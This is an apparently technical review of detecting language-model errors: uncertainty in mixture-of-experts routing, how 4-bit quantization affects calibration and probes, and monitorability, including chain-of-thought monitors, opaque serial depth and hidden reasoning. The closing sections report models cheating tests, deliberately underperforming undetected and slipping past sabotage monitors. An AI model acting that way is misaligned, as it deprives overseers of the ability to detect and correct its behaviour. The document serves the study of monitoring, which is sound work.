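The case for probabilistic routing is stronger when the goal is a new signal from inside the model, which temperature scaling can't provide. Li and Wicker fine-tuned Granite on OpenBookQA and tested whether signals from its router could distinguish those questions from others. The entropy of the ordinary router's weights separated them with an average AUROC of 0.652. The total variance of the random logits reached 0.749, and router entropy after applying the learned temperature reached 0.743. The learned temperature alone was close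 to chance, at 0.509.

Most of the gain came from subjects unlike those in the training set. For medical questions, the AUROC was 0.679 with the ordinary router's entropy and 0.844 with the variance of the logits. For easy science questions, which resemble the training set, it was about 0.61 with both measures.

This pattern fits the idea that routing reflects unfamiliar input, but it fits equally well with the simpler idea that routing reflects topic. Medical questions use different vocabulary from elementary science questions, whether or not the model can answer them. The variance would help catch errors only if it were higher for the medical questions the model gets wrong than for those it gets right. Li and Wicker don't report that comparison.

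On Granite, the full version with correlated noise adds only 1.07 percent to the model's arithmetic operations and 1.15 percent to the memory it needs while running. The abstract's figure of less than 1 percent holds for the learned temperature (0.67 percent) and for a version that ignores correlations between experts (0.77 percent).

Li and Wicker also present probabilistic routing as a fix for brittleness. They added noise to the token vectors of Qwen1.5-MoE and compared the experts chosen before and after. They measured overlap as the number of experts in both sets divided by the number in at least one. At the highest noise level in their main results, the overlap was 0.53 with the ordinary router and 0.61 with the random logits. The model picks four experts, so an overlap of 0.6 means three of the four stay the same.

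The paper's description of the noise as minute is misleading. The appendix sets the noise in each entry of a vector to a fraction of the vector's average length. With a fraction of 0.01 and 2,048 entries, the total noise is about 45 percent as long as the vector (0.01 × √2,048 ≈ 0.45). Noise that large might reasonably change any router's choice. At a fraction of 0.001, where the noise is about 5 percent as long as the vector, the ordinary router's overlap was 0.94.

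### Uncertain experts instead of an uncertain router

*Bayesian Mixture of Experts For Large Language Models* (Dialameh, Rajabzadeh et al., 2025) leaves the router unchanged and treats the experts' weights as uncertain. It uses the Laplace approximation, which is applied after fine-tuning and doesn't require retraining. The method measures how sharply the model's loss would rise if the weights in each expert's second layer changed. If the loss would hardly rise, many other values would fit the data about as well, so the method treats those weights as more uncertain than weights for which the loss would rise steeply. The model's prediction then takes this range of plausible weights into account.

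On a small version of WinoGrande, a test of how models resolve pronouns, it cut the ECE of Qwen1.5-MoE from 31.2 to 3.1 percent and that of DeepSeek-MoE from 32.6 to 2.5 percent. On MMLU, Qwen1.5-MoE's ECE fell only from 14.0 to 11.5 percent, and DeepSeek-MoE's rose from 10.1 to 11.5 percent. That increase contradicts the text's claim of the best ECE on every benchmark.

The early layers seem to matter most. Qwen1.5-MoE's ECE on OpenBookQA was 13.5 percent when Dialameh and colleagues left the first quarter of its layers untreated, 6.6 percent when they left the last quarter untreated, and 5.8 percent when they treated every layer. They list temperature scaling among their baselines but give no results for it.

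Both methods have been tested only on multiple-choice and true-or-false questions, where the model's confidence is the probability of a single short answer. In a long answer, the router selects experts anew for every token, so a method would have to combine hundreds of uncertain selections into a score for one claim. Li and Wicker leave longer answers to future work, as do Dialameh and colleagues. Both papers report calibration within each task, but not how well the new confidence scores rank right answers above wrong ones.

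## Quantization

A mixture-of-experts model saves computation, but all its parameters still have to fit in memory. Quantization saves memory by storing weights with fewer bits. Developers usually release weights at 16 bits, so a model with 8 billion parameters needs 16 gigabytes. Rounding most of the weights to 4 bits reduces that to 4 to 6 gigabytes, which fits on the graphics card of an ordinary computer.

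Quantization also allows a cleaner comparison than the other design choices, because the 16-bit model and its 4-bit copy have the same layout, training and data. They can still give different answers and make different numbers of errors.

### How rounding changes an answer

The simplest method, symmetric rounding, divides the weights into groups and gives each group an evenly spaced grid. With 4 bits, the grid can use the integers from −7 to 7:

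scale = largest absolute weight / 7

rounded weight = scale × round(weight / scale)

For a group with weights 0.62, −0.31, 0.08 and 0.95, the scale is 0.95 / 7, or 0.136:

| Original weight | Weight / scale | Stored integer | Rounded weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.62 | 4.57 | 5 | 0.68 |
| −0.31 | −2.28 | −2 | −0.27 |
| 0.08 | 0.59 | 1 | 0.14 |
| 0.95 | 7.00 | 7 | 0.95 |

The smallest weight grows by 70 percent. One unusually large weight stretches the grid for its whole group, which is why many methods use small groups, such as 64 weights. Using more bits also reduces the rounding error. *When Flat Minima Fail* (2026) uses the same rule at 8 bits, with 127 in place of 7, which would leave all four weights above unchanged to two decimal places.

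A layer multiplies its weights by the entries of a hidden state and adds the products. If the four entries are 1, 2, −1 and 0.5, the sum is 0.395 with the original weights and 0.475 with the rounded ones. Later layers receive the altered value and add their own rounding errors, so the logits change too.

Suppose a model is choosing between Hartford and New Haven, and Hartford's logit is higher by 2.0. The softmax gives Hartford a probability of 1 / (1 + e^−2.0), or 0.88. If rounding reduces the margin to 1.5, the probability falls to 0.82.

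If rounding shrinks every margin by a quarter, the effect is the same as a temperature of 1.33. This changes calibration, but when each question has two possible answers, it doesn't change how they rank by confidence across questions. A temperature of 0.75 restores the original confidences. Uneven changes are worse because they can alter the ranking. Suppose a correct answer has a margin of 2.0 and a wrong answer to another question has a margin of 1.6, so their confidences are 0.88 and 0.83. If rounding changes the margins to 1.5 and 1.8, the confidences become 0.82 and 0.86. The wrong answer now has the higher confidence, and no single temperature can restore the original order.

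Where the margin is small, rounding can change the answer. *Why Does Post-Training Quantization Work?* (2026) reports that rounding a model's weights to a 4-bit format lowered accuracy by an average of only 0.43 percentage points over six benchmarks, but changed the most probable next token at 8.3 to 12.7 percent of positions, depending on the text. A single different token can change the rest of an answer, so the 16-bit model's errors don't perfectly predict those of its 4-bit copy.

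### GPTQ, NF4 and what "4-bit" covers

Most of the studies below use one of two 4-bit methods. One of them, GPTQ, runs a small sample of text through the model and rounds each layer's weights a few at a time. After each step, it adjusts the remaining weights to offset the rounding error, which keeps the layer's output close to the original.

NF4 needs no sample text. It replaces the even grid with 16 levels that lie closer together near zero, where most weights are. In the example above, NF4 would keep 0.08 at 0.08 but move 0.62 to 0.69. Many researchers apply it with the bitsandbytes software library.

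GPTQ takes more computation than plain rounding but doesn't always give better results. *Calibration and Transformation-Free Weight-Only LLMs Quantization via Dynamic Grouping* (2025) compares methods on seven benchmarks. Llama 3.2 1B averaged 57.2 percent at 16 bits, 55.6 percent with bitsandbytes, 54.6 percent with plain rounding and 54.5 percent with GPTQ. The 3B model averaged 63.1, 62.0, 62.1 and 61.4 percent, in the same order.

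The label "4-bit" also does not specify which numbers a developer has rounded. *Transforms for LLM Quantization* (2026) describes two versions of one Meta model that both have 4-bit weights in the main layers and also round activations, the values that pass through those layers, to 8 bits. Tests that round only the weights may therefore poorly predict how well a probe would work on either version.

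The damage grows quickly below 4 bits. *Audit at the Precision You Deploy* (2026) tested how quantizing one model affected a preference it had learned in training. Quantizing to 8 bits changed nothing, a transition appeared at 4 bits, the model's ordinary answers got worse at 3 bits, and the model broke at 2 bits.

### Calibration

*When Quantization Affects Confidence of Large Language Models?* (Proskurina, Brun and colleagues, 2024) found that 4-bit GPTQ lowered models' confidence in the true label. The drop varied between models and was largest on examples where the original model was already unsure.

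The softmax alone could produce that pattern. If a margin falls by 0.5, confidence drops by 12 percentage points when the margin started at 0.5, by 6 points when it started at 2.0, and by less than half a point when it started at 5.0. Similar shifts in every margin would therefore leave confidence almost unchanged for the most confident answers, including the wrong ones, so rounding is unlikely to expose those errors by lowering the model's confidence.

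*Quantized Can Still Be Calibrated* (Zhong, Wang and colleagues, 2025) makes the strongest claim that quantization harms calibration. It compares Llama 3.1 8B, Mistral 7B and Qwen 2.5 7B with their 4-bit copies on science and everyday-reasoning questions, using two confidence scores. The first compares the probabilities the model gives to "yes" and "no" when asked whether its answer is correct. The second is the confidence the model states after seeing alternative answers.

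The 4-bit copy had higher calibration error in 41 of 48 comparisons. The table averages the relative changes over both sets of questions and both confidence scores. Zhong and colleagues introduce the UBCE measure.

| Model | Brier score, bitsandbytes | Brier score, GPTQ | UBCE, bitsandbytes | UBCE, GPTQ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | +10.7% | +25.9% | +6.5% | +12.3% |
| Mistral 7B | +2.1% | −1.1% | +1.0% | +0.5% |
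| Qwen 2.5 7B | +2.7% | +17.7% | +3.0% | +8.6% |

Llama and Qwen got clearly worse with GPTQ, while Mistral hardly changed. The harm was less uniform than the count of 41 out of 48 makes it look, because 25 of the 41 increases were below 5 percent.

Neither measure isolates calibration. UBCE adds up the confidence given to wrong answers and the confidence withheld from right ones:

UBCE = P(wrong) × (mean confidence when wrong) + P(right) × (1 − mean confidence when right)

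A model that always reports a confidence of 0.70 and is right 70 percent of the time is perfectly calibrated, but its UBCE is 0.42. If its accuracy and confidence both fall to 0.67, it remains perfectly calibrated, but its UBCE and Brier score both rise by 5 percent. A small loss of accuracy could therefore explain many of the small increases.

Zhong and colleagues also conclude that quantized models are less confident when they are right and more confident when they are wrong. For the yes-or-no score, either uneven damage or an even shrinkage of margins could cause this. Suppose "yes" leads by 2.0 for a right answer and trails by 2.0 for a wrong one. If both margins shrink to 1.5, confidence in the right answer falls from 0.88 to 0.82, and confidence in the wrong one rises from 0.12 to 0.18. The ranking doesn't change, and a single temperature would restore the scores. Comparing AUROC before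 and after quantization would help distinguish the two kinds of damage, which Brier scores and UBCE can't do.

As a remedy, Zhong and colleagues propose a soft prompt, a few trainable vectors added to the model's input while its weights stay frozen. They trained these vectors on questions from the same two datasets to make the correct answers more probable. Calibration error fell in 38 of 48 comparisons, but for Qwen, UBCE on the yes-or-no score rose by 40 to 53 percent in all four comparisons.

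The soft prompt probably does more than undo the effects of quantization. Quantization changed Mistral's Brier scores by at most 3 percent, but the soft prompt lowered them by 26 to 44 percent. The 16-bit model might improve just as much with the same training, in which case the gap between it and the quantized model would remain.

Singh and Sajjad (2025), in *Interpreting the Effects of Quantization on LLMs*, reach a milder conclusion. They tested 4-bit NF4 and an 8-bit method on Phi-2, Llama 2 7B, Mistral 7B and two Qwen 2.5 models. The tasks included reading comprehension, common-sense questions and classifying film reviews. Each answer was a single token, and they used its probability as the model's confidence. They measured calibration with a metric similar to ECE, but with an equal number of answers in each group.

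Quantization mostly caused small changes in calibration error. The error stayed level or rose in the Qwen models and tended to fall in Mistral. In Llama 2, it rose on some tasks and fell on others at 4 bits, but fell consistently at 8 bits.

The two studies conflict less than their conclusions suggest. The largest increases that Zhong and colleagues found for Qwen came from GPTQ, which Singh and Sajjad didn't test. With bitsandbytes, both studies found only modest changes in Mistral and Qwen. The studies also tested different versions of Llama and used different confidence scores. Asking a model to judge its answer adds a step in which rounding can change the result, whereas a one-token label needs only one prediction.

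Bit width explains less of the disagreement. *Audit at the Precision You Deploy* found that 8-bit quantization made no difference, but in Singh and Sajjad's tests the 8-bit copy of Phi-2 lost 17 percent accuracy on film reviews. The 8-bit method in bitsandbytes rounds the inputs to each layer as well as the weights, which may be why it did more damage than rounding the weights alone.

Checking calibration alone can also miss a large drop in accuracy. When Llama 2 was quantized to 4 bits, its accuracy on a test of recognising toxic comments fell by 14 percent and its average confidence fell by 13 percent. When both fall by similar amounts, the gap between them may hardly change, even though the model makes many more errors.

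Quantizing to 4 bits can still be sensible for short answers. *Towards Uncertainty-Aware Low-Bit Quantized LLMs for On-Device Inference* (2026) tested Qwen 2.5 models with 7 to 72 billion parameters at 2, 4, 6 and 8 bits. It allowed only a fixed list of answer tokens and applied temperature scaling to their logits. It recommends 4 bits, particularly when the prompt includes a few examples.

### Probes on 4-bit models

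*Hallucination Is Linearly Decodable from Mid-Layer Hidden States in Quantized LLMs* (Aiersilan, 2026) reports some of the highest probe scores on quantized models. The study used NF4 copies of the instruction-tuned Llama 3.1 8B, Mistral 7B and Qwen 2.5 7B. Aiersilan trained linear probes at every layer and compared the best one with two sampling-based methods. One was self-consistency, and the other measured how much hidden states vary between sampled answers. Another detector used attention entropy, which is higher when a token's attention is spread over more of the text. The table shows the range of AUROCs across the three models.

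| Dataset | Linear probe | Sampling-based methods | Attention entropy |
|---|---|---|---|
| TruthfulQA | 0.904–0.915 | 0.433–0.541 | 0.489–0.603 |
| HaluEval, questions with a supporting text | 0.997–0.998 | 0.439–0.529 | 0.866–0.941 |
| FEVER, claims to check | 0.921–0.960 | 0.425–0.527 | 0.580–0.686 |
| Simple facts, such as capitals | 0.998–1.000 | 0.489–0.528 | 0.639–0.774 |

The sampling methods could not work on these benchmarks, because the benchmarks supplied the answers. For a question about Connecticut's capital, such a test would contain one item with the answer "Hartford" and another with "New Haven". The probe reads the model's hidden state after the supplied answer, so it can respond differently to the two items. A sampling method uses only the question and generates new answers to it. Its score measures the model's uncertainty about the question, which is the same for both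 items. Its expected AUROC on such pairs is therefore 0.5, even if it detects the model's own errors well. Aiersilan acknowledges this mismatch and doesn't conclude that sampling is a poor method in general.

When the model writes its own answers, the ranking can reverse, with sampling-based methods outperforming linear probes. *DECK* (Chauhan, 2026) tested Llama 3 8B on 500 TriviaQA questions. The best sampling-based method reached an AUROC of 0.810 with five samples per question, while linear probes at four layers reached 0.70 to 0.74.

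The probes' near-perfect scores are also partly due to the data. The simple-facts dataset has 400 items, half of them true, but they cover only 78 facts. Aiersilan divided the items at random within each class, so the same fact could appear in both the training and test sets. The reported scores are for the best of 29 or 33 layers, on test sets of only about 80 items.

On HaluEval, the probe may partly detect how an answer is written. Attention entropy in the first layer separates right from wrong answers with an AUROC of up to 0.941. Aiersilan attributes this to attention concentrating on the supporting text when it backs the answer. But in a layer this early, the signal could also come from answer length or from words that match the text.

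Aiersilan didn't run the models at full precision, so the study can't show whether quantization weakened the probes. Chauhan compared precisions more directly, running the same questions and answers through 16-bit and 4-bit (NF4) copies of Llama 3 8B and training a separate probe on each copy's last layer. The probes reached an AUROC of 0.74 at 16 bits and 0.72 at 4 bits. With 250 test questions, the confidence intervals extend about 0.06 either side, so Chauhan found no clear loss but could have missed a small one.

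Both probes failed on unanswerable questions, with AUROCs of 0.43 and 0.44. Layer choice mattered more than numerical precision. A probe at layer 8 of the 16-bit model reached 0.63, which is still a weak signal.

### Llama 3.1 8B: a strong signal and almost none

In Aiersilan's study, probes on a 4-bit copy of Llama 3.1 8B had AUROCs of 0.914 to 1.000, but Carmichael found almost no signal in the same base architecture. Carmichael measured observability, which counts only what a probe adds to output confidence in predicting token loss. The score was 0.093, and it fell to −0.002 after a stricter control for what a small network can read from the last layer.

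The two kinds of score are on different scales, but for a balanced yes-or-no label, a rank correlation of 0.093 corresponds to an AUROC of about 0.55. The gap between the scores is still large after this conversion, and differences in what the probes had to detect can explain it.

The biggest difference is probably that Carmichael removes information about the model's confidence and Aiersilan doesn't. When a benchmark supplies "Berlin" as the capital of France, Llama should give that answer a very low probability, and a probe can score well by detecting this. Aiersilan doesn't include the probability of the supplied answer as a baseline, so readers can't tell how much the probe adds to it.

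The probes also have different targets. Carmichael's predicts token loss, while Aiersilan's is trained on similar examples and only has to separate a true answer from a false one. A model could clearly represent the difference between Paris and Berlin without having any extra signal about which ordinary words it will mispredict.

Results on TruthfulQA depend heavily on test design, even in models with good observability. Aiersilan's probes reached 0.904 on Mistral and 0.915 on Qwen, while Carmichael's Wikipedia-trained probes were near chance on falsehoods that the same two models stated confidently.

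Quantization probably doesn't explain the gap, since rounding would have to create a strong truth signal that the original model lacked. A researcher could test this by having Llama 3.1 8B write its own answers at 16 and 4 bits, then comparing a probe with the answer probabilities on each set.

### Sampling at 16, 8 and 4 bits

Rounding affects sampling-based detectors by changing how often a model generates each answer. In the two-answer example, the fall in confidence from 0.88 to 0.82 raises the entropy from 0.37 to 0.48 nats. A detector with a threshold of 0.40 would then flag the question, even if the model's preferred answer stayed the same.

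*Semantic Uncertainty Quantification of Hallucinations in LLMs* (Vipulanandan, Premaratne and Sarkar, 2026) compared hallucination detectors on models run at 16, 8 and 4 bits. The 116 experiments covered eight models of 1 to 13 billion parameters, on trivia, reading comprehension, search questions and arithmetic. The detectors' AUROC fell slightly as precision fell, but their ranking stayed largely the same. AUROC fell more for ordinary semantic entropy than for the researchers' own variant, especially on TriviaQA and SQuAD.

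Their variant first adjusts the probability of each answer, with a larger adjustment where small disturbances would change that probability a lot. It then groups answers by meaning and calculates a different entropy:

Rényi entropy = −ln Σ_c P(c)²

For meanings with probabilities of 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1, this gives 0.62 nats, compared with 0.80 for the usual formula. Squaring the probabilities gives rare answers less influence. That might make the score less sensitive to the occasional new answer that rounding introduces, although the experiments don't separate this effect from the effect of adjusting the probabilities.

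The main comparison across precisions uses win rates, the share of experiments in which one method beats another. Win rates don't measure how much detection worsens, because they would stay the same if every method lost 0.05 of AUROC. The models also differ between precisions. For sentence-length answers, the 16-bit tests cover three Llama models, while the 8-bit and 4-bit tests add two Mistral models. The short-answer tests on chat models are better matched, with eight experiments at each precision, and they showed larger declines for ordinary semantic entropy.

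At every precision, the methods that compare meanings also beat a classifier trained on final hidden states. Aiersilan found the opposite, possibly because the models in these experiments wrote the answers themselves. The classifier might have come closer with a better choice of layer or token.

### What to refit after quantization

Good results from a newly trained probe don't guarantee that an old one will keep working. Chauhan found an average cosine similarity of 0.98 between the last-layer hidden states of the 16-bit and 4-bit copies, and describes the disturbance as slight. For two vectors of equal length, though, a similarity of 0.98 means that the difference between them is about a fifth as long as either vector:

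√(2 × (1 − 0.98)) = 0.20

The effect on a probe depends on the direction of the difference. A change at right angles to a linear probe's weights has no effect on its score, while a much smaller change along them could matter. Cosine similarity mostly reflects the largest components of the hidden state. The signal that Carmichael found in GPT-2 lay almost entirely outside the directions of greatest variation, so a high similarity is weak evidence that quantization preserved such a signal.

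There seem to be few direct tests of whether an error probe trained at full precision still works, unchanged, on a quantized language model. *ApexQuant* (2026) uses a suitable design on two image models, one for satellite pictures and one for tissue samples. It trains a new classifier at each precision to measure whether the information is still there. It also applies the full-precision classifier unchanged, to test whether the information is still in a form that classifier can use. If only the old classifier fails, retraining can solve the problem.

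For a language model, the check should use answers from the quantized copy, with new correctness labels, because the copy may make different mistakes. The following settings may need to change:

| Detector | What to refit | When |
|---|---|---|
| Calibrated confidence | Temperature and threshold | After every change of precision |
| Linear probe | Threshold | If AUROC holds but the flag rate changes |
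| Linear probe | Weights, offset and possibly the layer | If AUROC falls |
| Sampling-based detector | Threshold, plus the sampling temperature if someone tuned it | If the flag rate or AUROC changes |

Any confidence control also needs to be refitted for the 4-bit model. A regression fitted on the 16-bit model may not remove all the confidence information from the 4-bit model's probe scores, and the remaining information would make the probe look more useful than it is.

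If the old probe fails, the rounding experiments in *Audit at the Precision You Deploy* suggest a way to find out why. They add the 4-bit rounding errors to the 16-bit weights in different forms, including with all the signs reversed and with the errors shuffled within each group of 64 weights. These changes keep the sizes of the errors but remove their original pattern. If the probe failed equally under every version, the amount of noise would be the likely cause. If it failed only with the original errors, a different rounding method might preserve the signal at the same number of bits.

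## Monitorability as a design criterion

People who design or choose a language model usually weigh what it can do against what it costs to run. They could also consider its *monitorability*, meaning how well people can detect the model's errors from what it exposes, at a given cost. The UK AI Security Institute's *Technical primer* (2026) uses the word more broadly to include detecting unauthorised actions, but it lists mistakes first among the things overseers may need to detect.

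A customer can measure monitorability directly by running each candidate model, together with the intended detector, on several hundred questions with known answers. A developer who hasn't trained the model yet has to rely on smaller trial models or on a number calculated from the design alone. Capability and cost are poor guides to monitorability. Pythia 1.4B predicts text better than Pythia 1B, but its observability score is less than half as high. Rounding Llama 3.1 8B's weights to 4 bits with GPTQ saved memory but raised its Brier score by about a quarter.

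### Counting the errors that get through

The basic calculation is

undetected errors = error rate × (1 − share caught)

Suppose model A gets 10 percent of questions wrong and a detector catches 60 percent of those errors, so 4 percent of its answers are undetected errors. Model B gets only 8 percent wrong, but the detector catches 40 percent of its errors, so 4.8 percent of its answers are undetected errors. B therefore produces 20 percent more undetected errors than A, even though it makes fewer errors overall.

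A's undetected error rate is 4 percent. If a detector caught 40 percent of B's errors, B would let fewer errors through undetected than A as long as its error rate was below 6.7 percent (4 / 0.6). Below 4 percent, it would do so even without a detector.

False alarms also cost money. If the detector wrongly flags 10 percent of correct answers from either model, the counts per 1,000 answers are:

| | Model A | Model B |
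|---|---|---|
| Errors | 100 | 80 |
| Errors caught | 60 | 32 |
| Errors missed | 40 | 48 |
| Correct answers flagged | 90 | 92 |
| Answers to check | 150 | 124 |

Suppose a check costs $1 and always finds any error. If each missed error costs $10, the total is $550 for A and $604 for B. If each missed error costs $2, B is cheaper, at $220 compared with $230 for A. The totals are equal when a missed error costs 3.25 times as much as a check. A hospital would probably be above that ratio, and a website that suggests films might be below it.

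People check 26 more of A's answers than B's, but that doesn't fully account for the 8 more errors caught with A. For B to match A with 26 more checks, 31 percent of the extra flags would have to be real errors. Only 26 percent of B's current flags are, and lowering a threshold usually adds less accurate flags.

The cost of running the detector can reverse the ranking. If catching 60 percent of A's errors takes ten extra samples per question at one cent each, that adds $100 to A's total, bringing it to $650. Overhead varies widely among detectors. A linear probe adds almost none and probabilistic routing adds about 1 percent, while collecting InnerExpert's router signals makes generation take two and a half to three times as long.

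The two large Qwen3 models that Tao and colleagues tested show how much depends on the detector. The sparse model got 33.8 percent of questions wrong and the dense one 30.3 percent. Their AUROCs don't directly give the share of errors caught, but a rough estimate is possible if the scores of right and wrong answers follow bell curves of equal width. At a threshold that flags 20 percent of correct answers,

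share caught = Φ(√2 × Φ⁻¹(AUROC) − 0.84)

where Φ(x) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below x. This gives:

| Detector | Sparse: caught | Sparse: undetected errors | Dense: caught | Dense: undetected errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stated confidence | 52% | 16.4% of answers | 44% | 16.9% of answers |
| Agreement with ten samples | 62% | 13.0% of answers | 67% | 10.0% of answers |

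Stated confidence detects errors about as well in the less accurate sparse model as in the dense one, but sampling works clearly better on the dense model. A monitorability figure therefore means little unless it is reported with the detector, the false-alarm rate and the kind of question.

### Readable and hidden reasoning

Developers already debate one tradeoff between efficiency and monitorability. Reasoning models write out intermediate steps, called a *chain of thought*, before they answer, and a person or another model can read them. A designer can instead let the model do some of that reasoning in its hidden states. This saves computation because the model generates fewer tokens, but it leaves less text to read.

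Most of this debate concerns misbehaviour, such as cheating on a programming test, rather than unintentional errors. Results from one problem carry over only partly to the other. A model's reasoning may reveal a plan to cheat, but if the model has wrongly learned that New Haven is the capital of Connecticut, there is no plan for its reasoning to reveal.

The case for readable reasoning depends on how information moves through a transformer. Within one pass, it moves up through the layers and across from earlier tokens, but never back down. A result from the last layer can reach the first layer only through a token that the model writes. If a problem needs more consecutive steps than the layers can carry out, the model has to write some of those steps down.

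Brown-Cohen, Lindner and Shah of Google DeepMind made this argument quantitative in *Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth* (2026). They define *opaque serial depth* as the length of the longest chain of dependent operations between two points that people can read. They count only simple operations that take one or two numbers, so adding n numbers has a depth of log₂ n (rounded up), because pairs can be added at the same time.

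Their worked example is a tiny network with one input, two hidden layers of four units each and one output:

- In the first hidden layer, each unit multiplies the input by a weight and sets negative results to zero, which takes 2 steps.
- Each unit in the next layer multiplies four inputs by weights, adds them in two rounds and sets negative results to zero, which takes 4.
- The output multiplies four inputs by weights and adds them in two rounds, which takes 3.

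The total is 9. Doubling the width of both hidden layers would add only two steps, one for each of the longer sums, whereas another hidden layer of four units would add four.

Strictly, the depth is that of the shallowest reasonably sized circuit that computes the same function. Nobody knows how to find that circuit in general, so Brown-Cohen and colleagues calculate upper bounds. For Google's Gemma 3 1B, the bound with T tokens of text is

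4,370 + 8 × log₂ T

which comes to 4,490 at the model's maximum of 32,768 tokens. For Gemma 3 27B it is 11,662, so a model with 27 times as many parameters has only 2.6 times the depth.

A change of design can matter far more than a change of size. In this table, L is the number of layers, D the width and T the number of tokens:

| Design | How the bound grows |
|---|---|
| Transformer with readable reasoning | L × (log T + log D) |
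| Recurrent layers, which pass a running summary from token to token | (L + T) × log D |
| Reasoning passed from step to step as hidden states | L × number of steps × (log T + log D) |
| Memory that keeps hidden states from one query to the next | No limit in terms of L, T and D |

If Gemma 3 1B reasoned for 1,000 steps in hidden states, its bound would rise from 4,490 to about 4.5 million.

Brown-Cohen and colleagues also suggest that mixture-of-experts models have lower depth than dense ones. Their software calculates a depth of 4,096 for a mixture-of-experts design with 11 billion active parameters and 11,268 for the dense Gemma 3 12B. But much of the gap comes from the number of layers, which is 28 in the mixture-of-experts design and 48 in Gemma. The models also differ in width, and the first was set to 512 tokens while Gemma was set to its maximum, so the comparison is weak evidence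 of how expert layers alone affect depth.

### Deciding what counts as readable

Opaque serial depth depends heavily on which points in the computation count as readable. *An Operationalization of Opaque Serial Depth* (Sheffield, Westover and colleagues, 2026) proposes a rule for deciding this before training starts. A point counts if pretraining first taught the model to produce human-understandable output there, the developer hasn't since added new kinds of output, and the model still treats that output as the same kind of data. Ordinary text tokens meet these conditions, but hidden states fed back into the model don't, and neither do blends of several tokens' vectors, which don't occur in pretraining.

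For a standard transformer with width d and text length S, the resulting depth is roughly

L × (4 × log₂ d + log₂ S + 17)

with the logarithms rounded up. An invented model with 100 layers, a width of 8,192 and 131,072 tokens of text would have a depth of 8,600. Doubling its width would raise that to 9,000. Running its layers twice, as a *looped transformer* does, would raise it to 17,200, and looping adds hardly any parameters.

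Sheffield and colleagues found no depth above 17,000 among the open models with readable reasoning that they examined. Depth in those models has grown slowly in recent years, so doubling it through looping would equal years of ordinary growth.

The rule deliberately ignores most of what happens in later training. If reinforcement learning turns a model's reasoning into gibberish, the depth stays the same because the tokens still started out as language. Sheffield and colleagues regard the high depth of one open model, DeepSeek-V4-Pro, as a flaw in their definition, since it comes from long chains of operations that do very little computing.

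Depth limits how much a model can work out without writing. But recalling the wrong capital for a country takes few consecutive steps, so even a shallow model can do it without showing any sign of the error in its written reasoning. Low depth is therefore much weaker reassurance about factual errors than about complicated plans.

### What readable reasoning costs

OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (2025) describes 13 evaluations in 24 environments. Some add something to the prompt, such as a hint, and test whether a monitor can tell from the reasoning why the model's behaviour changed. Others use problems with only a few possible solutions and test whether the monitor can tell which one the model used. Others test whether the monitor can predict a property of the output, such as whether code cheats its tests.

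OpenAI's summary score, g-mean², combines detection with false alarms:

g-mean² = share of target cases caught × share of other cases left unflagged

A monitor that catches 80 percent of cases and wrongly flags 10 percent of the rest scores 0.72. One that flags everything scores 0.

In almost every setting, monitors that read the chain of thought did much better than those that saw only actions and final answers. Models that reasoned longer were generally easier to monitor. Reinforcement learning made little difference to monitorability in the two large training runs that OpenAI examined.

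A larger model does more computation per token, so it may need to write out less of its reasoning. To study the effect of size, the researchers trained a family of models over a hundredfold range of pretraining compute, with the larger models both deeper and wider. They gave every model the same reinforcement learning problems in mathematics, science and programming, ran each at several levels of reasoning effort, and compared monitorability at equal capability.

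OpenAI found that a small model that reasons at length can roughly match a large model that reasons briefly, while being easier to monitor. However, the small model needs extra computation, which OpenAI calls a *monitorability tax*. OpenAI uses the same term for the small loss of capability that can come with switching to the smaller model.

A hypothetical example shows how the tax arises. Computation per token is roughly proportional to the number of parameters. At one unit per billion parameters per token, a 70-billion-parameter model that writes 500 tokens uses 35,000 units, and a 7-billion-parameter model that writes 8,000 tokens uses 56,000, or 1.6 times as much. The user also waits for 16 times as many tokens. OpenAI left waiting time out of its comparison.

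The evidence on size is only suggestive. OpenAI trained each model only once, and the medium-sized one was well off the trend. The capability tests also resembled the training problems. Because depth, width and pretraining compute grew together, the experiment can't show which of them makes a model harder to monitor.

OpenAI also asked the model a follow-up question after its answer, such as whether it had used a hint. Reading the reasoning behind the reply improved monitoring, especially when the model had reasoned little the first time. Reading only the reply helped less. An operator could ask follow-up questions only about suspicious answers, which would require much less extra compute.

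Other developers can run much of the same test because Guan, Wang and colleagues (2026) released most of the datasets and the scoring code in *Open Sourcing Monitorability Evaluations*. They also included a fix for cases where random noise obscures the effect of an intervention.

### Monitoring without the text

Hidden reasoning can be visible to someone with access to the model's internals. *Does Out-of-Sight Equal Out-of-Mind in CoT Monitorability?* (2026) compares models that reason in text with models that replace the text with a few hidden vectors. The experimenters gave each model questions with and without a hint. If the hint changed the answer, they counted the model as relying on it, then tested which monitors could detect this.

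In this experiment, the type of task and the monitor's access to internals mattered more than whether the model reasoned in text. In mathematics, the correct answer constrains the steps that lead to it. If a hint suggests 42 and the written steps lead to 38, a monitor can detect the mismatch, and monitors that read such traces could perform as well as a probe on internal activations. In question answering, a model can often write a plausible justification for whichever answer the hint suggested.

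*Does Out-of-Sight Equal Out-of-Mind in CoT Monitorability?* also reports that training monitors on text translated from the hidden vectors closed the gap with the probe in mathematics but not in question answering. When the test questions differed from the training questions, monitoring also held up better in mathematics than in question answering.

These results are consistent with OpenAI's finding that monitoring works much better when the monitor reads the model's reasoning than when it reads only the model's actions. The hint experiment also tested a probe, which can partly make up for missing reasoning text. Because a probe needs access to hidden states, the same architecture may be easy for its developer to monitor and hard for a customer who receives only the final answer.

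The hint experiment also tests only a simple case of hidden reasoning. The probe has to detect whether one hint changed one answer, which is a yes-or-no problem. A probe that can do this might still fail to reconstruct a plan with many steps.

### The dispute over GPT-6 Astra

The trade-off between running cost and legible reasoning became a public dispute in September 2026, when The Information reported that OpenAI had used looping in part of its new model, GPT-6 Astra. *Why are AI safety experts alarmed* (Kahn, 2026) explains that looping can make a model considerably cheaper to run. OpenAI researchers replied that they had limited the looping to keep the model's reasoning legible. Several safety experts told Kahn that they worried less about Astra than about other companies copying the technique and taking it further.

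Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, said the company's current frontier models were within a factor of two of GPT-4's depth. OpenAI hasn't published GPT-4's architecture, so outsiders can't calculate their absolute depth from this. Sheffield and colleagues think OpenAI's earlier models may have been somewhat shallower than GPT-4. If so, Astra could be two or three times as deep as its predecessors.

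OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) acknowledges that Astra is less monitorable than the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra has more control over what its chain of thought contains and is less likely to include incriminating information there. When testers told it to evade monitoring, it could deliberately underperform without being detected, and it sometimes got past OpenAI's internal monitors on sabotage tasks.

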